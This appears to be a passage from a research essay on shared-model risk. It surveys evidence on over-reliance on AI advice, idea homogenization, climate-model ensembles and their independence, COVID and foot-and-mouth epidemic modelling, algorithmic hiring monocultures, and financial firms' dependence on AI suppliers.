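People get better at rejecting bad advice when they quickly find out that it was bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer difficult reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, an assistant with a record of good advice persuaded them 67 percent of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21 percent. Without that feedback, the two assistants were about equally persuasive, at 38 percent for the one with the good record and 48 percent for the one with the bad record.

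Many institutional decisions resemble the version without feedback. A board that decides to enter a new market may wait years to learn whether it was right, and by then other events will have affected the result. A sales department, by contrast, learns within weeks whether its monthly forecast was right.

In Shaw and Nave's third study, paying people for accuracy and giving them feedback raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*. Even then, they accepted most of the wrong advice.

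Higher stakes alone made little difference to accuracy in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In its second study, access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points and made people about 16 points less likely to withhold judgment. This reluctance to withhold judgment could be especially harmful in a review process, where "I don't know" would normally prompt someone to look for more evidence.

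More detailed advice is not a reliable remedy either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Richer displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

### The autopilot problem among underwriters

These experiments were short, but an underwriter may use the same model for years. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party says that an autopilot problem arises when an automated system takes over a task and the person who used to do the task now oversees the system. An underwriter in this position mostly decides whether to accept the model's estimate of a risk.

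People need frequent feedback on their own judgments to stay skilled, and overseers get less of it. The working party observes that older pilots can fall back on skills they learned before the autopilot, while younger ones may never develop them. It cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disengaged and the pilots, who had not been actively flying the plane, could not work out what was wrong.

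The working party therefore asks whether underwriters can still estimate a risk before they see the model's estimate. An underwriter who can't has nothing to compare with the model's figure. The working party also asks how well underwriters communicate with modellers, and whether the numbers come with written interpretations.

In the working party's scorecard for insurers, the autopilot problem counts for 10 points out of 100, compared with 14 for a lack of model diversity. A firm scores badly if the model produces most of its key figures so often, such as weekly, that no one has time to question them. The weights are partly expert opinion, so they are more useful for deciding what to examine than for estimating how many errors underwriters make.

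### Better ideas, but fewer different ones

AI can also make people's ideas more alike. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung. They had asked people to think of gifts, toys and new uses for household items, with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea, which outside evaluators rated for qualities such as innovativeness and usefulness.

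*New in Nature*, published by Wharton's Mack Institute, where two of the researchers work, reports that ChatGPT could make individual ideas more creative but made the group's ideas less diverse. When people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 6 percent of the ideas were unique with ChatGPT and 100 percent without it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". HR Dive reports that ChatGPT consistently narrowed the range of ideas across five experiments.

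*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student prize essay, wrongly says the toy experiment had nine participants who all chose the same name. The percentages rule that out, because a group needs at least 16 people for one unique idea to round to 6 percent.

The essay also cites a meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel that found the same trade-off across 379 experimental conditions. AI raised individual creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations but lowered the diversity of the group's ideas by 0.86.

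People can have similar ideas without making correlated errors. A toy's name is neither right nor wrong, and ten engineers who get the same correct answer have made no errors. People can also propose different ideas and still share a mistake. Five managers at the heat pump company might each suggest a different way to expand, while all assuming that orders will follow house-building.

Narrower thinking can still cause people to miss errors when their task is to imagine what could go wrong. If an analyst, a reviewer and a risk officer all ask one chatbot for the main threats to a forecast, they may all overlook the same threat. The brainstorming experiments did not test this, but their results make it plausible.

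A study of 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues is more relevant to error. According to Hatmi's summary, AI improved the quality of the consultants' work by 40 percent on tasks it handled well, but lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities.

### Did Metaculus forecasters pick up AI's errors?

In the second study in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro looked for AI's influence on real forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023 to see whether the crowd had moved towards the AI models' forecasts.

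The crowd's forecast had moved slightly towards the models' forecast, with a correlation of 0.20, but the crowd might have been learning more about what would happen. After Spiro allowed for movement towards the actual outcome, the remaining effect was 0.023 and could easily have been due to chance. An effect of that size means that if the models' forecast was 50 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved about one point towards it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one point in the opposite direction to nearly four points towards the models.

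The study detected no transfer of AI bias, but it could easily have missed one. Its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of the size observed, was only about 23 percent. Spiro estimates that a good test would need about 500 questions.

Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they had little reason to copy the less accurate AI models. And because the site publishes the median forecast, a few people who copied AI could not move it much.

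The timing is an even bigger limitation. The second set of forecasts began only two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the three models Spiro used did not come out until 2024. The result is therefore very weak evidence about forecasters who use AI every day.

Spiro's third study compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with the crowd's. The correlation between the two was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. One would expect it to rise if forecasters were absorbing the models' biases, but the drop could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.92).

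Spiro suggests that the models learned biases that people already had. If so, a model could reinforce a reviewer's mistake without introducing a new one, and the model's and reviewer's errors could be correlated even if the reviewer had never used the model. The evidence for this is thin, because the original correlation falls from 0.87 to about 0.55 without the technology category, which contains only 16 questions from before ChatGPT.

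### Testing several levels of review

None of these experiments had one person check another's work with the same AI system. Skitka's second study comes closest. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews using one aid, and found that crews missed events the aid didn't announce, and followed its wrong instructions, about as often as individuals did. If two people had independently missed events at the 41 percent rate from the first study, both would have missed the same event only about 17 percent of the time. But crew members share a task, while a reviewer's job is specifically to find mistakes.

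A more direct experiment would put people in chains of three: an analyst who prepares a forecast, a reviewer who can send it back, and a manager who approves or rejects it. Researchers would randomly give each chain no AI, AI for the analyst only, the same AI at every level, or a different AI at each level. Most cases would be ordinary, but a few would contain planted errors, either in the analyst's data or in the analyst's AI forecast. When the error was in the AI forecast, the file would include enough contrary evidence for a careful reader to notice it.

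The main measure would be how often an error got past all three people. Researchers would compare chains in which everyone had the AI with chains in which only the analyst had it, to see what happens when reviewers share the analyst's model. They should count slips separately from the AI's own mistakes, because a shared AI might help people catch slips while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Some reviewers could also record their own estimate before seeing the AI's, to test whether that keeps their judgment independent.

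The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers without the AI catch 50 percent of its errors and reviewers with it catch 35 percent. With one such error per chain, researchers would need about 170 chains in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

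## Climate and epidemic models

Climate scientists and epidemiologists have for decades compared many models of the same system, which the heat pump company never did with its demand model. Their experience shows how much an institution can expect models from separate teams to differ, and what happens when governments act on the results.

### Family trees of climate models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of cells and calculates how heat, air and water move among them. Clouds are too small for the grid, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas fitted partly to observations. Through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres run the same experiments so that anyone can compare the results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, used the CMIP3 generation of models for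 its 2007 report, CMIP5 for its 2013 report and CMIP6 for its 2021 report.

No one selects the models for variety. Any centre that wants to take part can, even if its model is largely a copy of another centre's. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) explain in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* that centres often take existing code, change some of it and give the result a new name, so outsiders can easily mistake it for an independent model. Centres also borrow whole components, such as an ocean model, use the same published formulas for the same processes, and check their results against the same observations.

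Researchers first traced these relationships without reading any code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperature or rainfall. Successive versions of a model grouped together, as did models from the same institution and models that shared an atmosphere component. In a sequel, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) extended the analysis to the newer CMIP5 models. These matched observations better than the older ones, and the poorest models had disappeared. But most were still closely tied to their predecessors, and some also shared ideas and code with one another.

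Two good models of the same climate should produce similar output even if they share no code, so Kuma and colleagues traced the history of the code itself for 167 models, using publications and the modelling centres' websites. They sorted the models into 14 families at first and 12 in the published version, which Stanley (2023) summarizes in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*. Three families supplied about 70 percent of the CMIP6 runs, up from about half in the two earlier generations.

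The two largest families grew mainly because other centres could get the code. One descends from an American model with public code, and the other from a European weather model that many centres license. Models with private code have few descendants, however good they are, so a family's share of the ensemble is poor evidence of its accuracy. The two families share an ancestor, but Kuma and colleagues counted them separately because they split in the 1980s and have since become large and varied.

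Models that share an ancestor do not always give similar results. In CMIP6, every model descended from the British Hadley Centre's atmosphere model is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than average, but sensitivities within the two largest model families are spread widely around the average.

### How many models are 24 models?

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) estimated how much independent information the CMIP3 models contained. They compared the average climate in each of 24 models for 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and sea surface temperature, and mapped each model's errors for each quantity.

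The maps looked alike. For rain and snow between December and February, even the least typical model's errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the average error of all 24. Pennell and Reichler removed this common pattern from every map to see how much the models differed otherwise. They then estimated the effective number of models in two ways:

- The first method takes two distant places, lists the 24 models' remaining errors at each, and calculates the correlation between the lists. If there are many independent models, such correlations stay close to zero. If there are few, the correlations scatter widely by chance. The actual scatter was about what nine independent models would produce.
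- The second method breaks the table of correlations between models into separate patterns and measures the amount of variation in each, λ. The effective number is (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals 24 if the variation is spread evenly over 24 patterns and 1 if all the models have identical errors. The result was 7.5.

Twelve of the 24 models contained about three quarters of the total information. Adding a 25th would have increased that total by only 1 to 1.5 percent, compared with about 4 percent for a fully independent model.

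Copied code explained little of this similarity. Nine pairs of models had significantly similar errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But removing six of these near-duplicates raised the effective number by less than 10 percent, so most of the similarity must have had broader causes, probably including similar grids, numerical methods and formulas for small-scale processes.

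When the error that all 24 models share is included, the second method finds them equivalent to only three to four independent models. The usual figure of about eight leaves out that shared error, so it is too high for judging whether the models' average is right.

Even this number measures variety more than accuracy. If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ, the second method gives n / (1 + (n−1)ρ²), but the accuracy of an average depends on ρ, not ρ². With the common error included, the average correlation between two models' errors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. By the formula for averaging correlated estimates, n / (1 + (n−1)ρ), averaging 24 such models is as accurate as averaging between 4.3 and 1.6 independent ones.

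Some of the error that the models share may come from the observations, since a fault in a satellite record would make every model look wrong in the same way. Pennell and Reichler reduced this problem by averaging the available records for each quantity. They measured errors in simulations of the present climate, and models with similar errors today could still project different future climates.

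### The models that warm too fast

The simplest way to use an ensemble is to weight every model equally, which climate scientists call model democracy. This gave reasonable results while the models' range roughly matched the range that other evidence supported.

According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18 percent of the new CMIP6 climate models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, meaning that they projected more than 5 °C of eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's likely range was 2.5 to 4 °C. Zeke Hausfather shows in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* that the average CMIP6 model also warmed about 25 percent faster than the real world did after 1970.

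Some of the rise in average climate sensitivity from CMIP5 to CMIP6 may have come from counting related models separately. Kuma and colleagues gave equal weight to the oldest ancestor of each model family and divided that weight among its descendants. This reduced the difference in average sensitivity between the two generations from 0.47 to 0.06 °C, but it widened the difference in how strongly a doubling of carbon dioxide heats the planet before any feedbacks. Giving each institute equal weight instead made the feedbacks in the two generations less alike, probably because institutes share so much code.

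For its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped using the plain average of climate models for its main projections of global temperature. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by their agreement with past temperatures, then combined that average with a simpler model tuned to the IPCC's own estimate of climate sensitivity. This lowered the warming projected for 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7 °C, depending on emissions.

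The IPCC published these adjusted projections only for global temperature and sea level. Scientists who studied local drought or harvests still had to use the original models, and many kept weighting them equally. A 2022 comment in *Nature*, *Climate simulations*, urged them to follow the IPCC's example.

A Carbon Brief article suggests that researchers leave out models with an implausible transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year. Keeping only models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C reproduces the IPCC's global projections but discards 40 percent of the ensemble, including models that may simulate regional rainfall well. Researchers can keep all the models by examining what each one predicts at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of the year it reaches that level. They then need a separate estimate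 of when the world will warm that much.

### When the yardstick is wrong

Weighting models by their past performance can introduce another shared error, because many studies may grade the models against the same record. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* that this has happened. Aris (2026) reports in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* that earlier studies graded the models on 1981 to 2014, when natural variability held temperatures down. Models that warmed faster than the real world over that period therefore looked worse than they were. Averaging several studies would not have corrected this error if they all used those years.

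Gyuleva and colleagues filtered out the natural variability and also tested the models against satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the planet. Their estimate of the transient response is well above the IPCC's. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) updated an older method with temperatures up to 2024 and got nearly the same number as the IPCC.

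| Source | Transient response, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (2021) | 1.8 °C | 1.2–2.4 °C |
| Boardman and colleagues | 1.81 °C | 1.28–2.33 °C |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | 2.25 °C | 1.9–2.6 °C |

The claim in Aris's article that the discarded models were right is premature. Gyuleva told Aris that the result needs confirmation from other sources, and Drew Shindell of Duke University was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good test of the models. Hausfather, who helped develop the method of screening out hot models, also considers the question open. The world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the 15 years to 2025, but he thinks natural variability probably caused part of that.

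A good match with the past can also be misleading because errors can cancel. Suppose one model produces 1.5 °C of warming from greenhouse gases and 0.3 °C of cooling from air pollution, while another produces 2.0 °C and 0.8 °C. Both match an observed warming of 1.2 °C, but the second will warm much faster as the air gets cleaner. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) shows that recent data can help distinguish between such models. In an idealized test that treated one model's simulated climate as the truth, adding the years 2015 to 2025 halved the variance of the estimated warming by 2050.

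Watson-Parris and colleagues propose reserving all observations after 2015 for testing models, since the developers of CMIP6 models tuned them to earlier data. This comes close to testing the models on new data, but the period is short, and Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that a single figure for recent warming cannot reliably rank the models.

The same caution applies to *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026), which weights 37 models by their fit to temperatures from 2016 to 2024. It projects somewhat more warming than some current methods, with less uncertainty. It combines multiple runs of the same model but treats models with a common ancestor as separate, so six of the 37 come from the Hadley Centre family. Researchers have had ways to reduce such duplication since at least 2015, when Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell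 published *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*.

Equal weighting remains common in 2026, despite what Watson-Parris and colleagues describe as growing evidence against it. They also write that scientists have not reached general agreement on how to use present observations to narrow projections. The next generation, CMIP7, is under way, and more than 30 centres expect to contribute, according to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*.

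### When agreement is evidence

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker considers what follows when all the models in such an ensemble agree on a prediction. Their agreement would make the prediction likely to be true if at least one of the models were likely to be right about it. It would also justify more confidence in the prediction if the models were much more likely to agree on a true prediction than on a false one. Parker argues that scientists have not shown that today's climate models meet either condition for interesting predictions about the future.

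The second condition matters because agreement is weak evidence when shared faults could have produced it, as with unanimous witnesses at a biased line-up. Suppose the chance that all 24 models predict a drier region is 90 percent if the region will become drier and, because of shared faults, 60 percent if it will not. Their agreement then raises the probability of drying only from 50 to 60 percent.

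Elisabeth Lloyd replies in *Model Robustness as a Confirmatory Virtue* (2015) that the models' common core can be a strength. Climate models all include the warming effect of greenhouse gases, which has much support from outside the models. They differ in many other assumptions, and there is separate evidence for many of those too. If such varied models all reproduce twentieth-century warming, their agreement supports the part they have in common.

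Jonah Schupbach's more general answer, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), is that a new model has to rule out a rival explanation for the old models' agreement, but doesn't have to be independent of them in every way. If scientists suspect that a result comes from one way of representing clouds, a good test is a model that differs only in how it represents clouds.

Parker and her critics disagree less than it seems. Lloyd's argument convincingly supports the broad claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but it gives much less support to a forecast of regional rainfall, where the uncertain parts of the models matter more. Schupbach's test works only for rival explanations that someone has thought of. At the heat pump company, a second model with a different link between house-building and orders would have been a useful check, but someone would first have had to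 doubt the original link.

### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Climate scientists may wait decades to check a projection, but epidemic forecasters can often check theirs within weeks. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of cases and deaths from more than 90 research groups. Each team assigned probabilities to a range of possible numbers for each week, and the Hub combined the eligible forecasts into an ensemble.

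At first the Hub averaged the teams' figures at each probability level. In July 2020 it switched to the median, which is less sensitive to one extreme forecast. It still gave every eligible team equal weight. If five teams predict 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 9,000 deaths, the average is 2,640 but the median is 1,100.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared the models' forecasts in *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*. From April 2020 to October 2021, the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths. It was the only model to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of the outcomes it forecast, although some individual models produced the single best forecast more often. Individual models varied greatly in accuracy over time and from place to place, and about a third of the 27 models evaluated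 did no better than a simple baseline. An official who had to choose one model in advance would have run a considerable risk of choosing a poor one.

The ensemble gave much less protection against error when the epidemic changed direction. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. The 95 percent prediction intervals, which should contain the outcome 95 times in 100, contained it less than half the time as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Ensembles still did better than other approaches overall, but at these moments, when hospitals most needed a warning, even the most accurate forecasts were unreliable.

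The teams used different methods but mostly the same reports of cases and deaths, which contain little information about a wave that has barely begun. An earlier signal of infection, such as virus levels in sewage, would probably have helped hospitals and health departments more than another team using the same case counts.

Several models can also miss the same change in an epidemic because they share assumptions about what might happen. In spring 2021, a related project asked six teams to project the epidemic under four combinations of vaccination and social distancing. *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering et al., 2021) reports that the teams projected a sharp decline in cases by July. Cases fell in June, but the more contagious Delta variant then caused a large new wave. The four scenarios had not included a variant like it, so using six models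 instead of one did little to prevent the error.

### The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic

Foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out in Britain in February 2001. In late March, on the advice of a scientific group that included several modellers, the government decided to slaughter animals on infected farms within 24 hours and on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. More than six million animals died from the disease or the efforts to control it, or about ten million by some counts.

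Three main teams advised the government, though critics have sometimes blamed "the model" as if there were only one. One team was at Imperial College London, another combined researchers from Cambridge and Edinburgh, and a third used a more detailed simulation at the government's Veterinary Laboratories Agency. The teams built their models differently, but all depended heavily on the agriculture ministry's records of farms and outbreaks, so agreement between them could not reveal an error in those records.

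In *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (2006), Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor call the models unvalidated and regard the episode as a warning about "scientific opportunism". In *Destructive tension* (2011), Mansley and colleagues argue that a ban on moving livestock and the traditional slaughter of infected herds had brought the spread under control a week before the cull of neighbouring farms began. They say the models used inaccurate livestock data, data from dissimilar epidemics, and highly improbable assumptions about how infected animals spread the virus.

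Tildesley and colleagues, who included members of the Cambridge and Edinburgh team, defended the policy in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (2009). They simulated the epidemic again with and without the cull of neighbouring farms, and found that fewer farms lost their animals with the cull, even counting those it emptied. They also found that officials had tended to cull the lowest-risk neighbours first, which made the policy less effective than it could have been.

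The two sides partly answer different questions, since a cull could have ended the epidemic sooner and saved farms even if the epidemic had already begun to shrink. But the defence depends on another simulation from the same line of research, so it shares some of the assumptions about transmission that the critics dispute. Evidence from outside the models, such as tests of how many culled neighbouring farms were infected, would be a stronger check. Those tests would still be hard to interpret, because recently infected animals may not yet test positive.

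### One pandemic on paper

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It assumed that no one could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with illness and death and gave too little attention to preventing them. The Inquiry found that the government virtually abandoned this strategy when COVID-19 arrived.

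The government's 2017 *National Risk Register* allowed for up to 750,000 deaths in a flu pandemic but only about 100 from a newly emerging infectious disease. COVID-19 was a new disease that spread on the scale of pandemic flu, which neither entry covered. The Inquiry criticized planning around a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios.

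The Inquiry also found that groupthink often undermined the advice ministers received before the pandemic. Advisers had too little freedom to dissent and too little outside challenge, while ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not question it enough. These findings rest on documents and testimony rather than a measured correlation, and people judge such advice more harshly once they know what happened. But the criticism that the written strategy covered only one kind of pandemic is hard to dismiss as hindsight.

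Here Britain relied on one scenario rather than one model. During the pandemic, a government committee called SPI-M-O compared results from several university teams, although newspapers often focused on a single model from Imperial College. With a dozen flu models, Britain could have estimated flu deaths better and still had no plan for large-scale testing and contact tracing. An institution can also have the reverse problem if it runs many scenarios through one model, as the risk office at the heat pump company did, or combines many climate models with one estimate of economic damage, as some central banks did.

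Climate scientists vary both the climate models and the emissions scenarios they run them on. CMIP7 has seven new emissions scenarios, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026). Comparing the results lets scientists separate uncertainty about what people will emit from uncertainty about how the climate will respond.

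## Hiring records and surveys of model use

Employers use hiring software for millions of small decisions, whereas governments used epidemic models for a few large ones. The large number of hiring decisions lets researchers count how often different employers' software rejects the same person. For most other kinds of shared model, the evidence comes from surveys of firms about the models they use.

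### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of pymetrics, a company that sold screening software to employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

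Applicants first played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a role, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role as examples of good candidates, and compared them with the results of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended about 58 percent of applicants. Employers made the final decisions, but each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, so managers probably never looked at most of the people the model did not recommend.

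The employers relied on some of the same applicant data as well as the same vendor. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any further application within 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would carry the same poor results into every application to a pymetrics client in that period. Giving each employer its own model would not fix this, because each model would still receive the same misleading results.

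Some employers also shared the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company, so 142 pairs of employers had a model in common. Applicants assessed by the same model at two companies got the same score from both. Few applicants were, so the study is mostly about different models from one vendor.

### No recommendation anywhere

Outcome homogenization means that the same people get the same result from many decision-makers. Bommasani and colleagues measured it by counting the people whom pymetrics recommended for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10 percent of those who applied to four positions and 4 percent of those who applied to ten.

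Some people would be rejected from every position they applied to even if the models had nothing in common. The independence baseline estimates how many. It uses each position's rejection rate to calculate how often every position would reject its applicant if each had a different, randomly chosen one. The actual rate was above this baseline for every number of applications, by far too much to be chance.

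By a rough calculation, if every position independently rejected between 42 and 50 percent of applicants, 3 to 6 percent of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation, as would at most 0.1 percent of those who applied to ten. The observed rate is modestly higher than this at four applications and roughly forty or more times as high at ten. But 84 percent of applicants applied only once, and only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent of that group who got no recommendation is about 21 people.

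Models that are only somewhat alike can produce such results. Suppose each person has a fixed chance of rejection at every position, and this chance varies between people according to a beta distribution. A correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between any two decisions about the same person is then enough for 10 percent of people to have all four of their applications rejected.

### A comparison with 83,000 invented applications

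Bommasani and colleagues made the same calculation for an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which companies called back. The share of applicants who heard from no one was close to the independence baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single provider.

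This comparison is weaker than it looks. The experiment generally did not send the same résumé to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one applicant if they shared a name, race, gender and several other traits. Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be otherwise equally appealing. Employers who want the same skills will often reject the same real people, but the invented applicants had few differences that carried over from one company to the next. The results would therefore probably be close to the baseline whatever software the companies used. A fairer test would put the same real people through the screening systems of several unrelated vendors.

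### Applying to every position

A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so the company could calculate how people would have fared at positions they never applied to. At the researchers' request, it did this for a random sample of applicants, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. The least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, or about 11 percent, so no applicant was rejected by every model.

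Every applicant in the sample got a recommendation from at least one model, which fits Hedden and Raghavan's doubts about total exclusion. But few people apply for hundreds of jobs. The least successful applicant would have about a one in three chance of getting no recommendation from ten of these models chosen at random.

Bommasani and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, in which they limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person had actually faced. This left an average of 145 models per person. People then had to apply to 25 positions for the share who got no recommendation to fall below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

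### Were the rejections mistakes?

The records do not show who would have done the job well. They would look the same whether the 21 people with ten rejections lacked something that all ten jobs required or the games mostly rewarded practice at computer games. In the first case the models were right every time, and in the second they made the same mistake ten times. An employer could find out which by interviewing and hiring some randomly chosen people the model had rejected, and later comparing their work with that of other recruits.

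Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, overstates the findings when it describes the tools as shutting the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply. The records contain the tools' recommendations, and the researchers do not know what hiring managers did with them.

The evidence on race does not depend on knowing who was qualified. US regulators look for "adverse impact", meaning that one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, no racial group fell below 80 percent, and pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reached a similar result. When they examined each position separately, about 11 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received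 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. The pooled test missed these disparities, though they do not prove illegal discrimination. An institution that checks only the average accuracy of its shared model could miss faults in the same way.

In other respects the study is a poor guide to a single institution. One employer does not review another's rejections, so the records contain no evidence of whether a second person using the same model would catch an error. The closest parallel is a large company whose departments all reuse one file on a candidate, a supplier or a customer. Vendors that screen applicants using résumés instead of games may also produce quite different results.

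### Catastrophe models in Bermuda

Some of the best figures on how many firms depend on a single model come from the Bermuda Monetary Authority, which supervises a large reinsurance market and asked insurers and reinsurers which vendors' catastrophe models they used. Heinrich and colleagues reproduce the answers for 2011 to 2017, when the three main vendors were RMS, AIR and EQECAT. The last row of the table is the total for all combinations that include RMS.

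| Share of responding firms | 2011 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used one vendor's model | 39.4% | 47.3% | 59.4% |
| Used two | 39.4% | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| Used all three | 21.2% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Used RMS, alone or with others | 93.9% | 83.4% | 81.0% |

Reliance on one model became much more common, but the sample was small. The percentages are consistent with 33 firms in 2011 and 37 in 2017, which would mean the number relying on one model rose from 13 to 22. A change in which firms replied could explain part of the increase.

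Over the same period, the market became slightly less dependent on its largest vendor. Fewer firms used RMS, and the share using only AIR rose from 6 to 19 percent. Variety in the models that firms use makes a market safer, as it did in the simulated insurance market, but a firm with only one model still has nothing to check its results against. These figures might therefore mildly encourage a supervisor, but they should worry a firm's risk officer.

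The survey counted only vendors' models, so a firm that used one vendor's model may also have had its own. The figures end in 2017, too early to show how AI has affected insurers' choices.

### Financial firms' dependence on outside AI

Financial supervisors now ask firms about AI more often. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on AI by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded to the survey, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The table compares the results with those of earlier surveys.

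| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Outside suppliers' share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Outside suppliers' share of the systems firms consider most important | not reported | 35% | 53% |

The regulators caution that the surveys differed in scope and in who responded, so the trends are approximate. Wraight (2026) adds in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the most important systems fell from 16 to 7 percent of the total, although their number rose. If so, the number of these systems from outside suppliers grew by more than half in two years.

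Firms know much less about outside systems than about their own. Wraight reports that 24 percent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of outside systems, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built, and that 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. In February, members of the AI Consortium, a forum the Bank of England and the FCA run with industry, noted that firms have little insight into how suppliers design and update their models (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). One update could change the advice many firms receive without any of them knowing why.

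In 2026, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the relationships that firms reported. This is the most quoted measure of concentration, but it is less relevant to shared error than concentration among model suppliers, because two banks that rent computers from one company can still run completely different models on them. If the computers fail, both banks lose their models, but neither gets a wrong forecast. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the three largest model suppliers had a 44 percent share in 2024. Switching suppliers may still be hard. An informal survey described in the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) found few alternatives for either models or computing power.

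A global survey suggests greater dependence on one company. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance [CCAF], 2026) covers both firms and financial authorities. *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (Seers, 2026) reports that 69 percent of all the survey's respondents, and 76 percent of those in the industry, relied on OpenAI. Just over half used Google's models and a little more than a third used Anthropic's. Those shares add up to more than 150 percent, so many respondents must have used at least two suppliers. But they may not have used one supplier's model to check another's. A bank might, for example, use one company's model for writing code and another's for credit analysis.

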